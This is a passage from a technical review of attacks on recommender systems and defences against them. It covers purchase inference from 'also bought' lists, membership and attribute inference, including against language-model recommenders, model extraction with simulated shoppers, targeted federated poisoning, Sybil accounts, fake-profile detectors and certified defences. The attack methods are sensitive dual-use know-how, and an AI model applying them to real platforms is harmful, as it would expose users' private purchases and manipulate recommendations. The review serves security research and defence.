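Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011) showed in *You Might Also Like* that an attacker can infer individual customers' purchases by watching how a shop's "customers also bought" lists change, even though those lists combine the purchases of many people.

Suppose a shop measures the similarity of two books $a$ and $b$ by

$$s_{ab}=\frac{n_{ab}}{\sqrt{n_a\,n_b}}$$

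where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of customers who bought each book and $n_{ab}$ is the number who bought both. Anna has publicly reviewed a beekeeping manual with 25 buyers and a bestseller with 10,000. She then buys a book about living with bipolar disorder, which 100 people already own. One of them also has the manual, and 40 have the bestseller. Her purchase doubles the book's similarity to the manual, from $1/\sqrt{25\cdot 100}=0.020$ to $2/\sqrt{25\cdot 101}\approx 0.040$. Its similarity to the bestseller rises only from 0.040 to 0.041.

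The medical book may now jump up the manual's list. Any of the manual's other buyers could have caused this, but if the book rises on the same day in the lists of five obscure products that Anna has reviewed, she is probably the buyer. The attacker only needs to see the public lists and know some of her earlier purchases. People often reveal what they have bought in reviews or on social media.

Calandrino and colleagues followed 999 frequent Amazon reviewers for a month. One of them had reviewed many gay-themed books and films. Another gay-themed film appeared in the related-items lists for five products he had reviewed, and at about the same time its sales rank improved from nearly 50,000 to under 20,000. The researchers inferred that he had bought it, and he reviewed it within a month. They could confirm a purchase only if the customer later reviewed the product, so the experiment doesn't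 show how often such inferences are right.

Other tests did measure accuracy. On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, the researchers knew 200 books belonging to each of three very active users. They could make 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or six with 90%. In a simulation with 10,000 Netflix users, they inferred 4.5% of active users' transactions with 90% accuracy, assuming that half of each user's history was public. These attacks do more than guess what someone would like. On Hunch, a site that published statistics about its users' answers to personal questions, the method got 74% of simulated users' hidden answers right, compared with 34% for a predictor using the same statistics.

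An attacker with Sybil accounts (many accounts controlled by one party) can learn even more from a neighbourhood recommender. If the system compares each user with the 20 most similar people, the attacker opens 20 accounts and gives each one the eight items the victim is known to have. Each account's nearest neighbours are then probably the other 19 accounts and the victim. In that case, any recommendation beyond the eight items must come from the victim's history.

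The passive attack is harder on large sites, where one purchase changes little, and on sites that rarely update their lists. A site can also defend against it by shortening its lists, because one purchase most easily changes the items near the bottom. Updating obscure products' lists only a few times a year would help too, but it would delay recommendations of an obscure book that suddenly became popular.

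### Was this person's data used?

Membership inference tests whether a particular person's data, or a single interaction, was in a model's training set. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, point out that a single interaction can reveal something as sensitive as a medical treatment. Learning only that someone shops at a large general store is a minor breach by comparison.

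An attacker usually sees only a list of recommendations, without the model's scores. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021) was early work on attacks under this restriction. A recommender that has learned from Anna's history should suggest items similar to those in it, while one that knows nothing about her is more likely to suggest whatever is popular. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) uses this difference directly. If $R$ is the list of recommendations, $H$ the person's history and $P$ a set of popular items, the attacker infers membership when

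$$\text{sim}(R,H)>\text{sim}(R,P)$$

Older attacks required a shadow model, a recommender that the attacker trains on known data to learn what members' lists look like. These attacks were much less accurate when the attacker didn't know what kind of data or model the real platform used.

Membership inference, which uses recommendations to guess whether a system trained on a person's data, can be wrong in both directions. People with ordinary tastes may get popular items even if the system has plenty of data on them. A collaborative filter may also suit someone perfectly without having used their data, because it learned from a person with very similar tastes. Membership inference also has a legitimate use: people can test whether a company trained on their data.

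Recommenders built on language models can also leak personal data through their prompts, because some include other users' histories there as examples of good recommendations. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to find out whether a particular person is among those examples. One is to submit the person's history and count how many of the recommendations repeat the person's earlier ones. The other is to replace an item in the history with something very different and ask again. If the recommendations hardly change, the model is probably following the example in its prompt.

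Both attacks worked well on films, books and beauty products. Asking the model whether it had seen the history also worked, but an instruction not to answer such questions stopped that. The instruction was much less effective against the first two attacks, because they consist of normal requests for recommendations. Even so, the privacy risk seems modest, because the attacker must already know the person's history and earlier recommendations. A successful attack mostly reveals how the company uses the data.

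*Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies models fine-tuned on users' data. The attacker knows 5% of the training data and trains a second model to behave as differently as possible on data that was in the training set and data that was not, while partly imitating the target model. A classifier then infers membership in the training set from several signals from the second model, including its confidence and prediction error.

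The measure of success is AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing would achieve 50%. Against T5, a fairly old language model, the new attack reached 94% on books and 90% on films, but only 68% on web bookmarks and 67% on music. The shadow-model attack reached 52% to 68%. Another existing method came within seven percentage points of the new one on every dataset, so the advance is smaller than the comparison with shadow models suggests. The new attack also learns from the target's output probabilities, which a shop would not normally show.

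### Guessing attributes and decoding vectors

Attribute inference means working out something a person never disclosed, such as gender or political views, from their behaviour. *RAID* (2025) describes the usual method. The attacker collects profiles of people whose attribute is known, trains a classifier on them and applies it to the victim's profile. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to predict gender from film ratings:

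$$P(\text{woman}\mid r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i r_i)}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the person's rating of film $i$, and training chooses the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. The classifier adds up weak evidence from many films, so no single rating has to reveal much. A platform could therefore leak someone's gender even if it never asked for it.

Companies sometimes share data with partners as vectors, assuming that nobody can read a list of several hundred numbers. Beková and Alves (2026) tested this assumption in *Encoded but Exposed* for vectors that a language model produces from item descriptions. Their attacker runs publicly available titles or descriptions through the same language model and looks for the closest matches to the shared vectors. They measure success by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct item's position among the candidates, so an attack that always puts the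 correct item first scores 1.

An attacker who had only the titles of 1,000 films scored almost 1 when one common language model made the vectors from titles and descriptions. When the vectors came from descriptions alone, an attacker using independently written descriptions scored 0.79 with 1,000 films and 0.71 with 5,000. Identifying the items can make an anonymised table of ratings readable, even though film titles aren't secret. If someone has mentioned a few of their ratings in public, the attacker may then be able to find that person's row and read the rest.

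Rewriting the descriptions to remove names and other identifying details reduced the 0.79 figure to 0.46. It also made the vectors less accurate for predicting ratings and ordering recommendations.

### Copying a model

In model extraction, an attacker collects the lists a recommender returns for many user histories and trains a copy of the recommender on them. The attacker can use the copy to run a competing service or as a surrogate model for designing poisoned data.

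The main difficulty is choosing the histories, because an outsider doesn't have the platform's real ones. Yue and colleagues showed in 2021 that invented histories could work against recommenders that predict a user's next item. Their method, SR-DFME, extends each history by picking at random from the recommendations the system has just returned. In *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as the shopper and chooses instead. The model receives the first and last items of a long history and a summary of the shopper's tastes, then picks something consistent with them. The attacker shuffles each list first, because the model otherwise favours items near the top, and adds some completely random histories to cover more of the catalogue.

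Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of recommender, using data on beauty products and games and data from the Steam games shop. The system returned 100 recommendations per query, and the attacker used 5,000 histories and knew the type of model. The table shows the share of the original model's top ten recommendations that also appeared in the copy's top ten, calculated across the nine tests.

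| Histories used to train the copy | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A limited sample of real ones | 71% | 60–81% |
| LLM4MEA | 70% | 51–81% |
| Completely random | 63% | 54–72% |
| LLM4MEA without the random histories | 60% | 29–79% |
| SR-DFME | 56% | 24–76% |

LLM4MEA did almost as well as real data, which is worrying for platforms that rely on keeping their data secret. The language model was only partly responsible for this result, since its histories alone did slightly worse on average than random histories alone. Combining the two probably works because the simulated shoppers show how the target model treats coherent tastes, while the random histories cover items that it rarely recommends.

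In one test, the language model cost $7.69 when it chose five items per query and about $38 when it chose one. A real attacker would also need accounts or sessions to build the 5,000 histories, each of which takes several queries. Platforms could limit the number of queries. They could also return fewer items, since the attack improved as lists grew from 10 to 200 items and few people browse that far.

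Another effective defence was to replace a random tenth of each list with other items. In the test on beauty products, this reduced LLM4MEA's agreement from 64% to 45% but didn't affect SR-DFME. Zhao and colleagues call the effect on recommendation quality slight, but a customer shown ten items would get one random item every time.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Defences like these make particular attacks harder without guaranteeing anything about the next one. Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one purchase or, for stronger protection, in everything one person did. A randomised program $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $S$,

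$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the output is therefore nearly as likely without the purchase as with it. This limits every membership attack on the output, including attacks not yet invented. An attacker who initially thinks the purchase is as likely to be in the data as not can be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. The limit is 52.5% for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 73% for $\varepsilon=1$, but over 99% for $\varepsilon=5$, which gives hardly any protection.

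The usual way to publish counts privately is to add random noise with an average size of $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest total change one purchase can make. If Anna already owns 100 products, her next purchase adds one to 100 of the counts behind the related-items lists. With $\Delta=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the noise on each count has an average size of 100. Two bestsellers with 10,000 shared buyers would still appear together, but a link between two obscure books with five shared buyers would be indistinguishable from noise. Recommendations would therefore get worse mainly for small sellers and people with unusual tastes.

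Regular updates make this worse. If a shop publishes new lists every day for a month and simply divides the same privacy budget among them, the noise becomes 30 times larger. More efficient methods exist for data that changes over time, but Calandrino and colleagues found that they failed for systems that publish a list for every item. Earlier researchers had built a private version of the similarity table with some loss of accuracy, but hadn't considered updates. In 2011, building a differentially private recommender that updates continually was still an open problem.

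### How federated training works

Federated training protects the raw data in a different way, by leaving it on users' devices. In the common design that *Spattack* attacks, the server stores the item vectors and the shared parts of the model, while each user's vector stays on that user's phone. In each round, the server sends the shared model to a selection of phones. Each phone compares the model's predictions with what its owner actually did, updates the owner's vector locally, and calculates how the item vectors should change. It sends back only these proposed changes. If $g_{d,i}$ is device $d$'s gradient for item $i$, $n$ the number of devices and $\gamma$ the step size, the server updates the item's vector $q_i$ by averaging:

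$$q_i \leftarrow q_i-\gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} g_{d,i}$$

Training on users' devices reduces what the server learns about people but doesn't make their data completely private. The model updates can reveal whether someone's data contributed to training, as He and colleagues note in their survey.

Federated training also makes manipulation easier. In ordinary training, an attacker has to find fake clicks or ratings that will move an item's vector in the direction they want. A hacked phone can send that change to the server directly, even if no history of clicks or ratings could have produced it. The server can't check the update against the owner's behaviour because it doesn't have that data.

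Earlier attacks tried to promote an item to all users, mainly in two ways. PipAttack made the item's vector resemble those of popular items, while FedRecAttack estimated real users' vectors and moved the item's vector towards them.

### Targeting a group with a few devices

In *Spattack*, Yan, Hao and colleagues describe an attack that promotes an item to a chosen group while trying to keep it out of other people's lists. One of their examples is a seller who wants to promote dietary supplements to older people. The attacker doesn't know anyone's age, but assumes that people who buy medicines and walking sticks are likely to be old.

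Each malicious device starts by inventing two sets of user vectors. It trains one set to like the medicines and walking sticks, and the other to like random products. It pushes the sets apart and adds similar products to the first set's interests, so that the two groups are easier to tell apart. The device then looks for changes to the model that minimise

$$-\sum_{u\in A}\log \hat r_{ut}-\sum_{u\in B}\log(1-\hat r_{ut})$$

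where $A$ is the imitation target group, $B$ the imitation of everyone else, and $\hat r_{ut}$ the predicted probability that user $u$ will choose target item $t$. The first sum rewards high predictions for the target group, and the second rewards low ones for everyone else. The attack also moves the target item's vector towards those of the medicines and walking sticks, and puts more effort into whichever group isn't yet getting the intended result. Finally, the device sends the server the resulting gradients as if they came from an ordinary user.

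The table shows the share of each group that had the target item in its recommendations after the attack.

| Data | Malicious devices | Target group, top 5 | Everyone else, top 5 | Everyone else, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 users | 0.2% (about 2) | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | 0.1% (about 6) | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam, 3,753 users | 0.2% (about 8) | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

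Spattack could reach an entire group with few devices, and it barely affected the overall quality of recommendations. With the same number of devices, FedRecAttack reached nobody, while PipAttack reached everyone on the larger film dataset but nobody on Steam.

The attack was less selective than it sounds. The percentages reported for other attacks on Steam would fit a target group of 61 people. If so, the 6.3% of other users that the attack reached were about 230 people, nearly four times the size of the target group. In top-ten lists, the attack reached more than half of the people it was supposed to avoid. An older attack, A-hum, did nearly as well in Steam's top-five lists, reaching the whole target group and 9.6% of the others.

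Controlling 0.1% of the devices on a large service would be expensive if each had to be a separate phone, but much cheaper if the attacker could run the app on rented computers.

### Robust averaging

A server can replace the plain average with a rule that gives extreme updates less influence. If five devices send changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50 to one number in an item's vector, the average is 10.16, almost entirely because of the last device, but the median is 0.2. Other rules discard the highest and lowest values, limit the size of each update, or keep only the updates that most resemble the rest.

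Yan and colleagues found that most of these rules didn't stop Spattack, whose updates look much like honest ones. The main exception was the median, which weakened the attack considerably on the film data, where many honest users had interacted with each item. But the median became ineffective when at least 1% of devices were malicious, and it made recommendations noticeably worse. Bulyan, a rule that combines several kinds of filtering, sometimes made the attack stronger.

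These rules come from general research on federated training and suit recommenders poorly because honest users' tastes differ so much. If only ten of 1,000 users are interested in an obscure film, the other 990 devices propose no change to its vector, so the median change is zero and the vector never improves. If the server counts only the devices that propose a change, a handful of malicious ones can outvote the ten honest ones. Yan and colleagues suggest keeping the median and a few updates close to it, but they didn't test this.

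### The less a server sees

A shop with central records can check whether an account bought the products it praised, or whether a thousand accounts opened on the same day. Under federated training, it may have only a model update from each phone, which is a set of numbers, and stronger privacy protections can hide even that. Roy and colleagues list homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, among the methods for protecting users of recommenders. If a company uses it to reveal only the sum of all the updates, nobody there can examine one person's update. But the server also can't calculate a median from the sum or find the device that sent a malicious update.

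Federated training therefore adds little privacy when the company needs the data anyway. An online shop needs a record of what it sold and where it sent the goods, so keeping purchase histories only on customers' phones would protect little and make fraud harder to detect. The case for federated training is stronger for data the company doesn't otherwise need, such as which articles someone reads in a news app.

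## Finding fake data and training models to withstand it

A platform that holds its users' records can search them for fake data before it trains a model. It can also train the model in a way that limits the harm from any fakes it misses. Both approaches do well in published tests, but the attackers in most of those tests do not try to get around the defence.

### Signs of a fake profile

The simplest detectors calculate a few numbers for each profile. One common number measures how far a user's ratings are from the average, and gives more weight to items that few people have rated:

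$$D_u=\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{m_i}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of items user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating and $m_i$ is the number of ratings it has. Suppose a fake profile gives five stars to an obscure book that has five ratings and an average of 2. It also rates nine bestsellers, each with 100 ratings, and is one star off the average on each. The obscure book adds 3/5 = 0.6 to the sum and each bestseller adds 0.01, so $D_u$ is 0.069. A user who is one star off the average on ten such bestsellers scores only 0.01. But an honest reader who loves the obscure book and gives the same ratings would also score 0.069, so a high score is a reason to investigate a profile but not enough to ban it.

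Another common statistic is a user's average similarity to their nearest neighbours, because fake accounts made from one template tend to be unusually similar to each other. In 2006 Burke and colleagues calculated such features from each user's ratings and trained a classifier to separate fake users from real ones. The methods in the survey by Feng and colleagues include calculating such statistics, using hidden features that a model learns, and mining the data for associations.

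Classifiers need labelled examples of fakes, which are scarce, but principal component analysis does not. It finds the few directions, or components, that account for most of the variation in a table of ratings. These correspond to widely shared tastes, such as a liking for action films. Real users usually share some of these tastes, so they get sizeable weights on the main components. An account whose filler ratings scatter randomly around each film's average reflects no real taste, so its weights are close to zero. The detector PCASelectUser lists the users with the smallest weights as suspects. In principle this works against the random and average attacks, but a profile copied from a real customer reflects that customer's tastes and should escape detection.

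### Looking for groups

An attacker can make each account look normal, but the accounts must still act together to promote the target. Detectors can therefore treat users and products as points in a graph and search for groups of accounts linked to unusually many of the same products.

Suppose a shop has a million honest customers who each review ten of its 10,000 products at random. About 43,000 pairs of customers would have three products in common by chance, so a matching pair is weak evidence that the accounts are fake. The chance that some group of five customers would share the same three products is less than one in a million. Real tastes are not random, and thousands of people have read all three volumes of a popular trilogy, so a group is more suspicious if the products are obscure and unrelated and the reviews appeared within a few days of each other.

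This approach can work even when the accounts belong to real people, which is an important advantage over checking single profiles. Sellers who recruit reviewers in the same Facebook groups probably hire some of the same shoppers, which would link their products. An attacker can weaken the pattern by using each account only once, but then needs many more accounts.

### How well detectors do

Detectors used to be hard to compare because researchers prepared their data differently and often didn't publish their code. To fix this, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) built *RecAD*, a shared library of datasets, attacks and defences. They tested six detectors against five attacks, including the random and segment attacks and Tang and colleagues' optimised attack.

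| Detector | Labelled fakes needed | Share of fakes caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | Many | 90–91% | 90–92% |
| CoDetector | Many | 84–86% | 80–84% |
| DegreeSAD | Many | 63% | 72% |
| SemiSAD | Few | 0% | No correct flags |
| PCASelectUser | None | 0–6% | 0–17% |
| FAP | None | 18–97% | 53–100% |

SemiSAD classified every account as genuine and was still about 90% accurate, because about 90% of the accounts were genuine. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a detector. PCASelectUser caught none of the random attack's accounts, which is surprising because it should be best at finding random filler ratings.

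The three detectors with plenty of labels look much better, but their tests were much easier. Their reported rates fit only a test in which about 39% of the accounts were fake. Their scores also barely change between attacks that work very differently, perhaps because most of the fakes were the same in each test. DegreeSAD, for example, caught between 62.7% and 63.2% of the fakes in all five tests.

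### Why most flags can be wrong

When fakes are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as they would with GuardAgent's checks on product titles. Let $\pi$ be the share of accounts that are fake, $t$ the share of fakes that the detector catches and $f$ the share of genuine users it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 genuine ones, so only about 31% of its flags are correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

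BayesDetector would do worse than this on the same platform. Against Tang and colleagues' attack, it caught 91% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5.4% of genuine users. With 1% of accounts fake, it would correctly flag 9,100 accounts and wrongly flag about 53,500, so only one flag in seven would be right. Smaller attacks make the share of correct flags even lower. If only 0.05% of accounts were fake, a level at which Mao and colleagues still saw an effect, the detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would catch 450 of the 500 fakes and wrongly flag almost 20,000 people.

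A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Another detector with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged accounts, would leave 8,100 fakes and 396 genuine users, so 95% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a genuine user with unusual tastes may well fail both tests. It makes more sense to combine different kinds of evidence, such as ratings with payment details or the time an account opened. The platform can also give a suspect account's data less weight instead of deleting the account.

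### Attackers who adapt

Detectors often rely on assumptions about how fake users behave, which attackers can violate. GraphRfi treats users as more suspicious when their actions differ from the recommender's predictions, on the assumption that fraudsters are unpredictable. But some optimised attacks choose each fake user's items from a model's own predictions, which makes the fakes more predictable than many real customers. FAP caught 97% of the segment attack's accounts in RecAD but only 18% of those from Tang and colleagues' attack.

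Language models make evasion easier. AgentSA's simulated shoppers were harder to detect than older fakes. An attacker who uses RAGAN tunes fake profiles against a detector, so a platform with a similar detector faces accounts designed to evade it. Yang and colleagues, who designed RAGAN, argue that researchers may have overestimated how robust recommenders are, because the older attacks used in tests were designed with little attention to stealth.

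### Asking a language model to judge accounts

Defenders can also use language models. A detector trained on one kind of attack detects only that pattern, while a language model may encode broader information about what shoppers normally buy. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this information to protect recommenders that predict a user's next item.

LoRec gives a Llama 2 model the titles and categories of the items in a user's history and prompts it to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. LoRec also uses a smaller network, the calibrator, which takes the same history and the recommender's predictions as input and is trained to match the language model's internal representation of the user. The calibrator is also trained on known fake users that the researchers generated with the bandwagon attack. Training treats all other users as genuine, although some may be fake,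 so it penalises extreme estimates.

LoRec then reduces the weight of suspects gradually. Every account starts with the same score $\xi_0$. At each update, an account that looks more suspicious than average loses one point, and the other accounts share the lost points equally. An account's weight in training is

$$w_u=\frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\xi_0)},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the starting score is 2, an account that looks suspicious in five updates in a row falls to −3, and its weight drops from 1 to about 0.05. If 30% of accounts lose a point at each update, each of the others gains 0.43 points. An honest customer who looks suspicious in one of five updates therefore ends with a slightly higher score than at the start.

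The tests used fake accounts equal to 1% of users and targeted unpopular items that the recommender had shown to almost nobody. On Amazon games data with 61,521 users, the random attack put an average target in the top 50 for 0.89% of users, or about 550 people. LoRec reduced this to 0.07%, or about 40. Across three datasets and up to four attacks, LoRec cut the share of users reached by 78% to 98%. It did well even against attacks that differed from its training examples, whereas GraphRfi, trained on the same examples, gave little or no protection on the games data. Ordinary accuracy was almost unchanged on news data, the only data with accuracy results in the paper.

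These results are good, but none of the attackers tried to fool LoRec. Its method works only if fake accounts look more suspicious than genuine ones on average. If an attacker's accounts look more normal than the average customer's, the same rule raises their weight, by up to 14% in the example above. A newer language model could probably write histories for such accounts, though it could also be better than Llama 2 at detecting fake accounts.

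Judging every account this way also takes a lot of computation. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe two designs that need less, both from research on cleaning up noisy data such as accidental clicks. In one, a conventional method picks out doubtful records and the language model examines only the hard cases. In the other, language-model agents write general rules that ordinary software can apply. A similar approach should work for fake accounts, but attackers may find written rules easier to work out.

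### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which disturbs a model's vectors while it learns, doesn't try to identify fakes. He and colleagues introduced the best-known version for recommenders, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), in 2018. It is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\Big[L(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\delta)\Big]$$

$L$ is the ordinary training loss and $\theta$ contains the model's user and item vectors. The inner step searches for the disturbance $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that harms the rankings most. The outer step adjusts the vectors so that the model does well both with and without the disturbance, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the disturbed version gets.

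Suppose a model's score for a film the user likes is 0.3 higher than its score for one they don't, and the two films' vectors are 2 apart. Moving the user's vector by 0.1 can shrink the gap between the scores by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the film they like still ranks higher. Moving it by 0.2 can shrink the gap by 0.4 and reverse the order. Training the model to withstand such moves pushes the scores further apart.

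This method trains the model against the wrong kind of attack. Its inner step finds whatever does the most damage to recommendations overall, while a seller wants to promote one product and has no reason to harm the rest. In the LoRec experiments, APR cut the reach of the random attack on games data by 58%, but it cut the reach of the bandwagon attack by only 16% and of one optimised attack by 2%. It also reduced ordinary accuracy on news data by 9%.

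Later versions disturb other inputs, such as image features. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on new short videos, which a platform has to rank by their content because nobody has watched them yet. The attacker edited a video's cover and title with captions, stickers and hashtags, trying up to 200 combinations against a simulated platform that compressed and cropped every upload. Without a defence, the best edit raised a video's rank by 29 percentile points among viewers interested in something else.

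A defence called AMR reduced this gain to 2.4 points but lowered ranking quality by 36%. Another, UAT-MC, lowered ranking quality by 13% and left a gain of 16.5 points. Neither defence reduced the gain when the attacker used keywords and fonts from outside the main experiment. Videos then gained 18.9 points with AMR, 19.5 with UAT-MC and 17.9 with no defence.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified methods try to end this contest by proving a limit that holds for every attack of a given size. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, presented the first such method for poisoned recommenders. If a user's top-$N$ list is $\Gamma_u$ without an attack and $\Gamma'_u$ after one, their guarantee is

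$$|\Gamma_u\cap\Gamma'_u|\ge r$$

for any attack with at most $e$ fake users. At least $r$ of the user's original recommendations survive, whatever ratings the fake users give and however much the attacker knows. The value of $r$ depends on $e$ and on the user. A similar calculation gives the minimum number of recommendations that the user will actually find relevant.

PORE trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and combines their votes. A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose sample includes it. On a film dataset with 943 users, PORE trains 100,000 recommenders by default, each on 200 users. About 49% of the samples contain no fakes when there are three fake users, but only 9% when there are ten. The proof compares the votes for each item with the votes an attacker could change. Roughly, if a film has 40% of the votes, its closest rival has 15% and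 the fakes can influence 10% of the recommenders, the film still wins by at least 30% to 25%.

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) randomly removes whole users and individual ratings before training each recommender, instead of using fixed-size samples, and assumes that each fake user rates at most ten items. This makes fake users more likely to disappear completely. The table shows the average number of relevant films each method guarantees in a list of ten, using the same film data.

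| Fake users | Share of genuine users | PORE | Node-aware Bi-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.03 (no attack) | 2.09 (no attack) |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.15 | 0.18 |

At an attack size of about 1%, the usual size in other experiments, both guarantees have nearly disappeared. The table gives the worst case that the proofs can't rule out, and the most damage that ten fake users could really do may be much smaller.

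PORE loses little accuracy when it isn't under attack. The precision of its top-ten lists ranged from 3% below to 12% above that of a single recommender, depending on the dataset and algorithm. Its main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. Each small recommender serves only the users in its own sample, so a service with a million users and samples of 500 would need two million recommenders to give each user 1,000 votes. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 recommenders, with samples of 5,000 users, on their largest dataset, which has about ten million ratings.

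The guarantee also doesn't cover the most common attack, which is promoting a particular item. If nine of a user's ten recommendations survive and the tenth is the attacker's product, the guarantee still holds even though the promotion succeeded. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that future work guarantee an upper limit on how many users see the target item. Their proof also assumes that the original data is clean and that the attacker only adds new users, so it doesn't cover fakes already in the data or an existing customer who accepts money for a five-star review.

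### A certificate for covers and titles

Wang, Cao and colleagues' own defence does limit promotion, though only by edits to a new video's cover and title. Evidence-First Ranking (EFR) scores the video mainly by frames from the video itself, after blurring any text in them. The cover and title can add only a small correction:

$$z=\hat z+\gamma\,g\,c,\qquad \lVert c\rVert\le 1,\quad 0\le g\le 1$$

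$\hat z$ is the vector computed from the frames, $c$ is the correction from the cover and title, and $g$ is smaller when the cover and title don't match what the video shows. A user's score for the video is the product of $z$ and a user vector of length 1. So no cover or title can raise the score more than $\gamma$ above the score from the frames alone.

With $\gamma=0.02$, the best edit the researchers found gained 5.4 percentile points, and the proof limits the average gain to 7.5. In a catalogue of 19,738 videos, 7.5 points is still almost 1,500 places. Ranking quality for established videos fell by about 4%. The share of relevant new videos in the top 100 rose from 11.3% to 17.0%, apparently because the cover and title had been making recommendations of new videos worse. On a second dataset, EFR gave similar protection but did not improve recommendations of new videos.

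EFR works because the model could mostly do without one of its inputs. The certificate doesn't cover changes to the video itself, and an attacker who replaced half of it with footage from a popular video gained 23.9 points. The certificate also applies only until people have watched the video. After that, the platform's normal model takes over, and fake views can influence that model.

### Judging a defence

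The table lists the main results for each defence. The experiments used different data and measures, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Attack | Result | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | Five existing attacks | Caught 90–91% of fakes | Wrongly flagged 5–6% of genuine users |
| APR | Up to four existing attacks, 1% fake users | Cut the share of users reached by 1–58% | Accuracy 9% lower on news |
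| LoRec | Up to four existing attacks, 1% fake users | Cut the share of users reached by 78–98% | Accuracy unchanged on news |
| PORE | Any ratings by ten fake users among 943 | Guaranteed 0.15 relevant films in ten | Precision 3% lower to 12% higher |
| EFR | Any edit to a new video's cover or title | Limited the average gain to 7.5 points | Ranking quality 4% lower |

LoRec has the best results against fake users, but those results come from attacks designed before it existed. A fair test would give attackers a copy of the defence and let them design fake profiles that both promote an item and avoid suspicion. RecAD doesn't test this either, because its attacks create fake users before the detector runs and don't adapt to it. PORE's certificate doesn't need this test because it covers every possible response by the attacker, but it protects against much smaller attacks and doesn't stop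 attackers from promoting an item.

A fair test of a defence also needs an attack that works when there is no defence. On RecAD's data from the review site Yelp, seven of the eight attacks left the target item in fewer top-100 lists than it reached with no attack, so any defence would look successful against them. Results can also be unstable. On film data, the Legup attack had the highest top-ten hit ratio of all the attacks before PCASelectUser removed suspected fake accounts and the lowest afterwards, although PCASelectUser caught only about 6% of Legup's accounts in the detection tests. Researchers should therefore report results without a defence and repeat each experiment several times, as the LoRec paper does.

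Realistic conditions can make an attack look much weaker. In the short-video experiments, invisible changes to a cover image got videos into the top 500 for 91.5% of the intended viewers, but for only 0.6% once the simulated platform compressed the image. *Spattack* criticises earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker has all or most of the platform's interaction data. This is a fair objection when judging an attack but, as Li and colleagues argued, a well-informed attacker is a stricter test of a defence.

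Feng and colleagues' complaint about the lack of work on real, unlabelled data is harder to answer. A platform could get some labels by watching sellers recruit reviewers, as He and colleagues did on Facebook, and then check how many of the resulting reviews its detector flags. Investigators could also examine a random sample of flagged accounts to estimate how many are genuine. Neither check would find every kind of fraud, but both would test a detector on real attempts to deceive the platform.

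## Limiting the influence of any one account

If no single account can do much harm, a platform doesn't have to work out which accounts are fake. Limits on influence can stop convincing fakes that a detector would miss. But they also restrict honest users, and they achieve little if an attacker can open new accounts for free.

### What an extra account costs

The name "Sybil" for many accounts under one party's control comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002). The paper argues that a large network can't keep such accounts out unless it relies on a trusted authority to verify identities. Without one, the only direct way for two unknown accounts to prove that they belong to different parties is to do something together that neither party could do alone. For example, a site might send every account, at the same time, a different puzzle that takes a computer a minute to solve.

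Douceur proves that an attacker whose computer is 50 times as powerful as the weakest one the site accepts can pass such tests for 50 accounts. The site must also test all accounts at the same moment, because otherwise one computer can solve the puzzle for any number of accounts, one after another. Letting existing accounts vouch for new ones doesn't help, because a large enough group of fake accounts can vouch for any number of others.

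Platforms therefore usually rely on an outside authority, such as a phone company, to verify accounts. To rate fact-checking notes on X, people must verify a phone number from a trusted carrier. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that meeting this requirement costs an attacker about $3 a month per account.

When accounts are easy to create, a cheater can abandon one with a bad record and return under a new name. A platform therefore can't safely trust a new account more than a known cheater, which penalizes honest newcomers for other people's abuse. If every new account gets even a little trust, someone who keeps opening accounts can do unlimited harm. A trial period doesn't solve this, because a fake account can vote for ten good items and then start cheating.

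### Influence that has to be earned

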